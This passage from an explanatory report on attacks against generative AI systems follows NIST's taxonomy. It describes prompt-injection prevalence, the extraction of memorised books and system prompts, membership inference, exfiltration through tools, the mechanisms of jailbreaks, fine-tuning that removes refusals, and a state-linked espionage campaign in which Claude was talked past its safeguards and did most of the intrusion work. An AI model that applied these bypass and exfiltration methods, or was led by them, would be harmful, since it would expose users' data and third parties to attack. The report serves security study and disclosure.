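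A tracker from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, measures how often models are compromised within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gemini's rate is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87 per cent, because it allows for 15 attempts. These were 15 different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, whereas CAISI repeated one attack 25 times.

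A high score on a fixed set of attacks also doesn't show how a model will fare against someone who studies it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked fairly robust, with an attack success rate of 11 per cent, until CAISI wrote attacks for it. Developers can train a model against known attacks, which improves its score even if new attacks still work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained another model to search for new attacks.

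A test may cover a bare model or a finished product, which might scan retrieved text with a second model or ask the user to approve a payment before the agent makes it. Testing with these safeguards off shows how the model behaves when they fail, but may overstate the risk to customers. Results with the safeguards on apply only to products that have the same ones. The model's settings also matter. On the replayed attacks, Kimi K2 failed 35 per cent of the time without a reasoning step and 30 per cent with one. The main competition had turned reasoning off for most models.

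### Injections on the open web

Competitions test what attackers can do but don't measure how common attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as tutorials on the subject. After checking, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

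Researchers found several thousand more prompts through search engines that index internet-connected servers, and sorted the combined total of 15,387 by apparent purpose, with some prompts having more than one. Most of the 8,894 disruptive prompts were requests for random or repetitive text. About 4,100 prompts were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to make automated visitors reveal themselves. Only 1,521 were meant to manipulate reputations by promoting products, forcing citations or favouring job candidates, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The reputation prompts are the clearest integrity violations in the set.

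These counts reflect the habits of a few website operators more than the number of attackers. For example, the 542 prompts for citations came from only two hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of injections. The practice seems to last, since about two-thirds of the pages for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

Most of the injections don't work. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each page to each model in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8 per cent of runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows an instruction was hidden, so the model has less evidence that the instruction is an injection. In six cases, a model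 pointed out the injection but still followed it. The experiment tested only summaries, and an agent with tools might behave differently.

Google ran its own scan of Common Crawl, using a model and then human reviewers to check suspicious passages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. These malicious attempts were mostly crude and looked like experiments by individual website authors. They became 32 per cent more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no count, so the increase may have been from a very small base.

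The security company Forcepoint found a similar pattern but was more suspicious of it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but that Forcepoint thought templates shared across several domains suggested organised tools. Shared templates are weak evidence of this, since people also copy prompts from one another.

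All of these scans could miss the attacks that matter most. Common Crawl lacks private email, company documents and most social media. A website can also show an injection only to particular AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page. A search for suspicious instructions won't find a poisoned document that merely states a false cash-flow figure.

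## How can an attacker obtain information the system should withhold?

An attacker can try to make a generative AI system reveal text from its training data, instructions and documents in its input, details of the model, or messages and files it can reach through its tools. NIST treats any of these disclosures as a privacy compromise if the information is restricted and the attacker has no authority to see it.

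### Why NIST calls this privacy

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" rather than "confidentiality", following other researchers in adversarial machine learning, who use "privacy" for attacks that expose either a model's parameters or its training data. They use "data confidentiality" more narrowly, for cryptographic methods that keep data secret during training. Several hospitals could use these methods to train a model without showing one another their records, but the finished model might still repeat part of a record to a user.

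The word "privacy" can mislead because NIST's category covers access to restricted information in the system, whether or not it is personal. A stolen system prompt, for example, may contain nothing about any person. A chatbot that guesses a stranger's state of health from her public posts may well invade her privacy, but it falls outside the category because it gives nobody access to restricted information in the system. A leak can harm the data subject (the person the data describes), the developer who trained the model, the deployer who built an application on it, or the user.

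### Memorised training data

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if someone could reconstruct the passage by examining the model in any way. An attacker extracts the passage by getting the model to output it. If a model without a search tool outputs a long and distinctive passage, it must have memorised that passage. A failed attempt at extraction proves much less, because another attempt might work.

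Careless training only partly explains why models memorise training examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a model may have to memorise some of them to come close to the best possible accuracy on new examples.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues are credited with the first practical extraction attacks on language models. They inserted canaries, made-up strings that are easy to recognise, into the training data and measured how strongly the model had memorised them. In 2021, Carlini and others extracted real training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by prompting it with many different openings and using a statistical test to pick out the responses it had probably memorised.

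If a prompt contains personal details, a model sometimes completes it with an email address, phone number or location. Attackers can generally extract more if they already know more, so a stalker who knows a woman's name and employer would probably extract more about her than a stranger would. An attacker who can fine-tune the model may also recover personal information from its pre-training data, and one who can poison the model may plant a backdoor that leaks data later.

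### How many attempts does it take?

The standard test for extraction uses 100 tokens of known training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They usually make the model choose its most likely token at each step, so repeating the test gives the same result.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test misses passages an ordinary user could extract. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct next token was only its second choice, so the test recorded a failure. When the researchers let the model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as many products do, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing all 50 tokens. A user would need about six attempts on average.

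The formula for repeated injection attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, also applies to extraction, where *q* is the chance that one sample reproduces the passage and *n* is the number of samples. If *q* is 1 per cent, 100 samples give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and about 300 give a 95 per cent chance. The formula fits extraction much better than it fits attacks on agents because each sample is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

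An attacker trying to extract a credit card number may need only one success in 300 attempts, because he can test each candidate elsewhere. If he had no way to check them, he couldn't tell the real number from the 299 false ones.

### Extracting whole books

The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it normally falls quickly with length. A model that gives each correct token a 90 per cent chance will produce 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A model that regularly reproduces much longer passages must therefore give almost every correct token a probability close to 100 per cent.

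Cooper and colleagues looked for memorised passages in 200 books, using 14 open-weight models. They moved a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated the chance that each model would reproduce the second half of a window when given the first. They counted a chance of at least 0.1 per cent as extraction. Most models had not memorised most books by this measure, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy.

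These models came without the refusals and output filters of a commercial product. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers had tried many randomly altered versions of the request. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

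| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Attempts needed to get past refusal | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | none | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | none | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and couldn't get any model to continue even the book's opening correctly.

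Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1's low score also reflects its refusals as much as its memory. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, after reproducing about 3,200 words, and the researchers found that starting from other chapters could reveal more memorised text. Harry Potter isn't a typical book either. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, and even so most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the text or less.

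The four companies were told about the attack in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems in December. Newer models have since replaced all four systems, so the figures are best read as evidence that the safeguards of the time did not reliably stop models from outputting memorised text.

Extracting copyrighted text mainly harms authors and publishers. It is an unusual privacy compromise, because a bestselling novel is not secret and the law restricts copying it rather than reading it. It meets NIST's definition only if "restricted" includes information that others may read but not copy. When the attacker must first get past a refusal, the attack also looks like misuse enablement, since the developer trained the model not to reproduce such text.

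The developer may also suffer, because a court could treat the model itself as an infringing copy and order its destruction, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Courts have not settled the question. Two American judgments held that training on books can be fair use, within limits, while a German court found that both the text a model has memorised and the text it outputs can infringe copyright. The German ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper.

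Extraction rates for famous books probably overestimate the risk to private individuals. Models tend to memorise text that they see repeatedly, and famous books appear many times on the web, whereas a private letter may appear only once. But even if the average extraction rate is low, an attacker may still be able to extract a particular person's phone number.

### Was this record in the training data?

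In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a rare disease, for example, an attacker who confirms that a man's record was in the training data also learns his diagnosis.

The simplest test uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in that data. But a model also predicts clichés and simple sentences well, even if they were not in that data. Better tests therefore compare the loss with an estimate of how predictable the text is in general, such as its loss under another model or how far a file-compression program can shrink it.

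In the strongest tests of whether a record was in a model's training data, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Few attackers could afford to train even one copy of a large commercial model.

Researchers usually evaluate these tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen member of the training set a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

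Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five of the tests that need less computation on models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). None scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. The researchers suggest that the scores were low partly because developers train models on enormous datasets and use most texts only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text.

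It is also unclear what membership means for ordinary language. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared somewhere inside it. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts from the training set, the tests confidently classified the edited texts as non-members. Yet *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a lightly edited text may still contain the sensitive information. For example, a model could learn a patient's diagnosis from a slightly different version of her record.

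Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but many of them used text written before the model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members, so a test could score well by recognising recent topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that methods with no access to the model can far outperform published attacks on the same flawed benchmarks. They propose comparing texts used before a certain point in training with texts used after it, because both come from the same source. *OLMo-Detect*, released in October 2026, matches members and non-members by quality, date and vocabulary, and includes a deliberately mismatched version to measure how much difference the matching makes.

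Duan's results left open whether membership inference is very difficult on language models or the low-compute tests were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. With 128 reference models per attack, the strong test did better than guessing, but its AUC was only about 0.55 to 0.70 on models trained in the usual way. The AUC rose when models were trained on the same data more than once. For one small model, it was 0.62 after a single pass through the full dataset and 0.74 after two passes through half of it.

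Stronger tests of whether a record was in the training data work better, but they remain unreliable for a typical record, even with resources that no ordinary attacker has. The largest model in the study had only about a billion parameters, and the AUC did not change steadily with size, so it is hard to predict how well the same test would work on a commercial model. AUC can also hide a few records that are much easier to identify than the rest, and texts that a model saw late in training tended to be more exposed. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as a member and how easily they could extract it, so low risk on one test doesn't rule out the other kind of leak.

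An attacker with many documents from one source has a better chance. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, report that membership inference succeeds when it combines evidence from whole documents or collections. A rough calculation shows why. If scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC for a single document is 0.55, then averaging the scores of 100 documents raises it to about 0.90. (This assumes that the errors are independent. Articles from one newspaper resemble one another, so the real gain would be smaller.)

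A newspaper may therefore be able to show that a developer used its archive to train a model, even though an attacker can't show that a hospital used one patient's record. The developer is the one with something to lose from the newspaper's test, which many people would regard as an audit rather than an attack. But NIST's definition depends on authorisation, so the newspaper counts as an attacker if the developer is entitled to keep its training data secret. Developers can limit the risk to individual records with differential privacy, a training method that bounds how much an outsider can learn about any one record.

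### System prompts and other text in the input

A model receives the system prompt and the user's question as one run of text, so it can repeat either one just as easily. The developer can add an instruction to keep the prompt secret, but this is only more text, and the user may be able to get the model to ignore it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 per cent of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

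The victim is usually the deployer, who may have put considerable work and expertise into the system prompt. A competitor could reuse it, and an attacker could study it for exploitable details, such as a description of the tools the system is allowed to use. But a model can invent a plausible system prompt, so an attacker can't be sure the extracted text is genuine without some way to check it.

An attacker can also reconstruct the prompt used to generate an image. PromptStealer, another method that Vassilev and colleagues describe, uses one model to describe the image's subject and a second to identify the prompt terms that set its style. The attacker needs only a copy of the image, which its owner may have published.

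Retrieved documents can be more sensitive than the system prompt. Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer general questions about its customer complaints. The developer expects it to summarise the complaints, but the model receives their full text, and a user may be able to get that text by asking for it. This harms the customers who complained as well as the company. Models can also repeat personal details from earlier in a conversation. In tests, some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8 per cent, although they sometimes attributed an address to the wrong person, which could harm someone who had nothing to do with the conversation.

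### Copying the model

A developer may spend a great deal on a model and then sell access to it without releasing its parameters. Model extraction attacks try to recover these parameters, or details of the architecture, from the model's answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that queries cannot recover a model exactly, and that even finding a model that behaves identically is computationally intractable in general.

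However, part of a model may be much easier to recover. In 2024, Carlini and others extracted one layer of commercial language models and a dimension of their architecture that the developers had kept secret. The attack exploits the last step in generating a token, in which the model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary.

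If *h* is 4,000 and *V* is 100,000, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but all possible lists lie in the same 4,000-dimensional space because each is computed from 4,000 numbers. An attacker who collects the scores from more than 4,000 varied queries can count the dimensions they span, which reveals *h*, and can recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attack works only if the attacker can see the scores or work them out, for instance from the token probabilities that some providers return.

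An attacker who obtains one layer is still far from having a working copy of the model, and the direct harm is that the theft exposes the developer's trade secrets. But knowledge of a model's internals can help with other attacks, which may later harm users.

Distillation copies a model's behaviour. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model until the student gives similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. In 2026, AI laboratories reported large-scale campaigns in which outsiders distilled their commercial models through ordinary queries.

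It's debatable whether this is a privacy compromise. A customer who pays for a million answers has permission to see all of them, and no single answer contains anything secret. The customer usually doesn't have permission to train a competing model on the answers, but that restricts how the customer may use the information, while NIST's definition is about access to it.

A million answers together reveal how the model behaves across a wide range of tasks, which the developer did not intend to disclose. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) define model extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries, so distillation fits their definition well. They put model extraction in a separate class from attacks that recover training data, whereas NIST puts both under privacy.

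Under NIST's wording, training a student model on answers that the teacher model's developer sold is probably not a privacy compromise, even if it breaks a contract and loses the developer a lot of business. Getting the model to reveal reasoning that the provider hides from customers is different, because that reasoning is restricted information. Opening accounts under false names gets around an ordinary access control and exploits nothing about how the model learns, so it belongs in a conventional cybersecurity taxonomy.

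### Leaks through tools and users

If a user gives an assistant access to her mailbox, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can use that access to obtain her mail, even if the assistant has memorised none of it. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

The information must then reach the attacker. An assistant with an email tool can forward it. An assistant without one may still be able to open web pages, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which the model requests a web address that contains the stolen data and points to the attacker's server. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. Some chat interfaces load images automatically, so an image address in the model's answer can send the data without a click from the user. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, allowed an attack of this kind.

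These attacks can harm other people as well as the user, because her mailbox also contains their secrets. A client who emailed her a contract may never have used an AI assistant and has no say in what the user's assistant can read. If she uses the assistant at work, her employer may lose trade secrets too.

An attacker can also try to obtain information that isn't in the system yet. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a chatbot received injected instructions to persuade the user to reveal her name. The model then leaked the name by requesting a web address that contained it, or by suggesting a link for the user to follow. A chatbot could ask for more sensitive details, such as a date of birth or an account number, in the same way, and the request might seem reasonable in a conversation about a tax return.

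An attacker can make a chatbot ask users for information about themselves and then leak their answers. NIST lists this attack under privacy, and Vassilev and colleagues describe such attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy. The attacker must first make the chatbot misbehave, because the information comes from users who answer its questions believing that the system works for them.

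## What is misuse enablement, and is it a compromised property at all?

Misuse enablement means getting around the restrictions a system's owner has set. The user who does this usually wants the system to do a forbidden task well. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a phishing email needs the email to be convincing, so he has no reason to slow the chatbot down or corrupt its answers.

### What counts as a restriction

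Vassilev and colleagues limit the category to circumventing technical restrictions, such as system prompts and safety training. Breaking a rule in the terms of service doesn't count. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write a phishing email at the first request has broken the provider's rules and perhaps the law, but he hasn't circumvented a technical restriction. The category does include a novelist getting past a chatbot's refusal to write a violent scene, even if her book harms nobody. It also includes a customer getting his bank's chatbot to do his homework, if the system prompt restricted it to discussing banking.

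In the definition, harm to others is only an example of what a restriction might prevent, so NIST can classify these attacks without listing forbidden uses. Developers forbid different things, but the same techniques often work against different models and for different kinds of misuse. Wording that gets past a model's refusal to write malware may also get past a refusal to write hate speech. An attack's seriousness depends heavily on the forbidden use, but the scheme doesn't measure seriousness.

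The "owner" is less clear here, because both the model's developer and the application's deployer can restrict how the model is used. A deployer who bypasses the developer's safety training, perhaps to sell content the developer forbids, is an attacker from the developer's point of view, but the deployer's customers may be using the product as the deployer intended.

### From "abuse" to "misuse"

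The 2024 edition called this category "abuse". Vassilev and colleagues defined it as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives, and gave examples such as promoting hate speech, inciting violence and producing malicious code. The 2025 definition asks whether the attacker circumvented a restriction. The two definitions give different answers in some cases:

| Case | Abuse (2024) | Misuse enablement (2025) |
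|---|---|---|
| A user gets past a refusal to write malware | Yes | Yes |
| A user gets hate speech from a model with no safeguards | Yes | No, there was nothing to circumvent |
| A novelist gets past a refusal to write a harmless scene | Unclear | Yes |
| A planted web page makes a chatbot summarise its sources wrongly | Yes | No, this is an integrity violation |

The last case shows a fault in the older scheme, which listed wrong summaries under both integrity and abuse. It also listed fraud, the spread of malware and a demonstration in which a chatbot denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In most of these examples, a third party turns the system against its user, whereas in the typical case in 2025 the user has a forbidden purpose.

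Vassilev told SC Media, a trade publication, that NIST changed the name to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. The new definition is wider because it covers any restriction, whatever its purpose, but also narrower because it applies only where there is a restriction. SC Media reports that the change brought jailbreaks, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention into the category. Jailbreaks, at least, were already in it, since the 2024 edition defined a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection for the purpose of abuse.

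The old idea also remains in use despite the new name. In a post for Cisco about the 2025 edition, co-authors Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce still describe misuse as repurposing a model's capabilities for malicious ends.

### Why safety training fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work, the first of which they called "competing objectives". A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two objectives, for example by adding a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. The opening matters because the training data contains few texts in which someone agrees to help and then abruptly refuses, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

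Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the opening, which committed GPT-4 to helping, with a neutral greeting. The model then stopped producing the harmful answers, so the commitment seems to have mattered, and not just the presence of an extra instruction.

The second reason is "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or a rare language even though its developer never trained it to refuse requests in that form. It then answers the request as it would any other.

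Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests in the study, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The models were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are long out of date. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, so the figure measures how often refusals failed, not how much help an attacker would have received.

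A high success rate doesn't prove that the explanation is right. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports the second part of the explanation, reporting that techniques a model resists separately can defeat it in combination. This would make complete coverage very hard. A developer who trains a model against 20 individual techniques would still face 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three.

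Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because a more capable model can interpret more forms of request, and its safety training must cover them all. They argued that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter can't recognise a harmful request in a form that only the main model can interpret.

Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. Vassilev and colleagues describe systems in which one model writes candidate jailbreaks, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. Other methods search for text that makes the target more likely to begin its response by agreeing, or start with an innocent conversation and gradually work toward the forbidden request.

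### Removing refusals by further training

An attacker who can change the model's parameters doesn't need clever wording. Through fine-tuning circumvention, he can train away the refusals and keep whatever capability safety training left in place. (Poisoning can have a similar result, if it plants a backdoor whose trigger acts as a jailbreak.)

If an attacker uses a provider's fine-tuning service, the provider can inspect his training data and test the resulting model. If he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the provider's filters, logs and account bans don't apply to him, and later fixes don't affect his copy.

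An attacker who removes an open-weight model's refusals is still limited by what the model can do. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports on a test by CAISI, the NIST centre behind the agent-hijacking tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability. If that gap holds, restrictions on a closed model keep a given cyber capability from a determined attacker for about eight months, after which he can get it from an open-weight model.

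NIST's definition fits open-weight models awkwardly. A person who downloads a model under a licence that allows modification could reasonably say that she owns her copy and nobody else's restrictions apply to it. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless list circumvention by fine-tuning under misuse, so they presumably treat the developer as the owner. The definition excludes accidents. The 2024 edition warned that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary business task can weaken its safety training, but a company that does this hasn't deliberately circumvented anything.

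### How well restrictions hold now

The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards reliably enough for a user to complete a harmful project that takes many exchanges. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes this from a single toxic reply. Davies, who works at the Institute and is also an author of the 2025 NIST report, says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months.

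That is a factor of 42, probably the same comparison as the 40-fold increase in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The increase applied to the best-protected models and to certain categories of malicious request, so safeguards against other requests may still be easy to bypass. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system the Institute tested could still be bypassed in some way.

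The seven hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak could stop a casual misuser, but only the first person to find it has to do that work. Anyone they share it with can use it immediately, until the provider notices and fixes it. The time to discovery is therefore a poor measure of how safe a model is once a jailbreak has begun to circulate. Automation may also shorten that time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Policy Pulse* reported in May that another of the Institute's universal jailbreaks had made a model produce forbidden cyber content on every query tested.

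More capable models aren't automatically better protected. Davies reports that capability scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, which fits Wei and colleagues' doubts about scale. He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

Much of that work goes into classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. The Institute's tests of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI responded by retraining classifiers and changing how it enforced its policies. The testers had access that no ordinary attacker would have, including to versions of the models without refusals and to the safety monitor's reasoning, so the count doesn't show how often an outsider would succeed.

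A classifier helps most when it catches the attacks the main model misses. Suppose that 5 per cent of attacks get past the model's refusals and 5 per cent get past the classifier. If the two fail independently, only 0.25 per cent of attacks get past both, but if both fail on the same inputs, the figure is still 5 per cent. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such failures may be correlated.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

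Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers got past these restrictions. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

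The operators got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and by using software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks. Security staff run scans and test passwords every day, so each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude didn't see the whole plan. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity continued for so long.

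The first method can be described as competing objectives, since the false story made helping look appropriate. It was also deception, and a human contractor might have believed the same story. The second method exploits a limit of any safeguard that judges requests one at a time. Better refusals wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a model that refused every scan would be useless to the many people who scan their own networks.

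Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take. Anthropic's claim that the attacks ran largely without human intervention therefore describes the labour more accurately than the decisions.

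Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. These were ordinary hallucinations. Nobody had attacked the system's accuracy, and the attackers would have preferred it to be more accurate.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the authorities and affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and improved its classifiers. This description comes from Anthropic itself, which could only see the part of the campaign that ran on Claude. The campaign may well not be an isolated case. Malpedia's entry on the 2025 report links to another Anthropic report, *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and lists 37 labels of the same type for it. The list doesn't show how many of these actors had to get past a restriction.

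### Is misuse just an integrity violation?

Anthropic intended Claude to refuse to help with espionage. GTG-1002 made Claude fail at this objective and produce output that served the group, which is enough to meet NIST's definition of an integrity violation. Almost any successful jailbreak seems to meet it too.

The definition of integrity doesn't require a deceived user, so it doesn't exclude misuse just because the attacker is usually the system's legitimate user. Misuse does differ from the case of the analyst who relies on a false cash-flow figure, because it usually doesn't betray anybody's trust in the system's output. But Vassilev and colleagues say that a user can violate integrity through direct prompting, for example by making an agent run harmful commands on the company's database.

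Harm to third parties doesn't distinguish misuse enablement from integrity violations either. Misuse can harm third parties, such as the people who receive a phishing email, but so can an integrity violation, as when a hijacked assistant sends malicious messages to the user's contacts. And the novelist who gets past a refusal may harm nobody, although her jailbreak still counts as misuse enablement.

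A better reply is that a jailbroken system otherwise works as designed. Wei and colleagues say that jailbreaks aim to elicit unsafe capabilities, not to cause model errors. The fraudster wants the chatbot to write as well as it usually does, and GTG-1002 would have benefited from a more reliable Claude. But in the planted-document case, the attacker needs the chatbot to be wrong about the firm's cash flow.

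This reply depends on whether refusing is part of the system's purpose. Suppose a photocopier has a detector that stops it from copying banknotes, and a forger fools the detector and copies some. The detector has failed, but the copying mechanism has worked as designed, so whether "the photocopier" has failed depends on which part one means.

The same is true of a chatbot with a separate classifier. The classifier is a predictive system, and an input designed to make it mistake a harmful request for a harmless one is an evasion attack, which the NIST index lists under integrity. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues also called this an integrity attack, when the hostile input was network traffic. The jailbreak therefore violates the integrity of the safeguard and enables misuse of the chatbot. When the refusal comes from the main model's own training, the safeguard is not a separate component,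 but the attacker has still defeated one function to use another.

Misuse enablement is not a system property like availability, integrity and privacy. If it compromises a property, the best candidate is the owner's control over how people use the system, and losing that control nearly always involves an integrity failure. NIST's term partly reflects this, since "enablement" describes what an attack makes possible rather than what it breaks.

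The category is still worth keeping because it identifies the user as the likely attacker. Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by banning accounts. If a malicious email had hijacked an innocent user's assistant, banning that user would have punished the victim. A single integrity category would group these cases together, even though the system's owner has to stop the user in the first and protect the user in the second.

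### Are jailbreaks security vulnerabilities?

Companies also disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security flaw or a failure of content safety, and the answer affects who may report one and whether anyone will pay for it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies. The vendors' policies treated the following problems as within scope at very different rates:

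| Problem | Share treating it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Traditional security flaws | 90% |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These percentages presumably cover only vendors that took a position on each problem, so each is based on few vendors. Even so, they clearly show that vendors usually accept reports of attacks that steal something or turn the system against its user, but often exclude attacks in which a user obtains forbidden content.

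A vendor can defend this exclusion. Jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't give someone access to another customer's account, and a bounty for every forbidden answer could attract many reports of minor variations. Training against one jailbreak may also leave many similar ones open, unlike a software patch, which can close a bug completely. Piao and colleagues note that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic behaviour, which makes them harder to classify and fix.

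However, Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved content safety. The database collects reports from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice an offensive image than a data theft, so it probably overrepresents content incidents. Even so, policies that exclude content problems leave out many of the failures the public sees.

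Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue for a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. They say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. This doesn't fully answer the vendors' objection, because a model can remain vulnerable to new jailbreaks after a company fixes the known ones. But ordinary software also contains undiscovered bugs, and companies still want reports of the ones people find.

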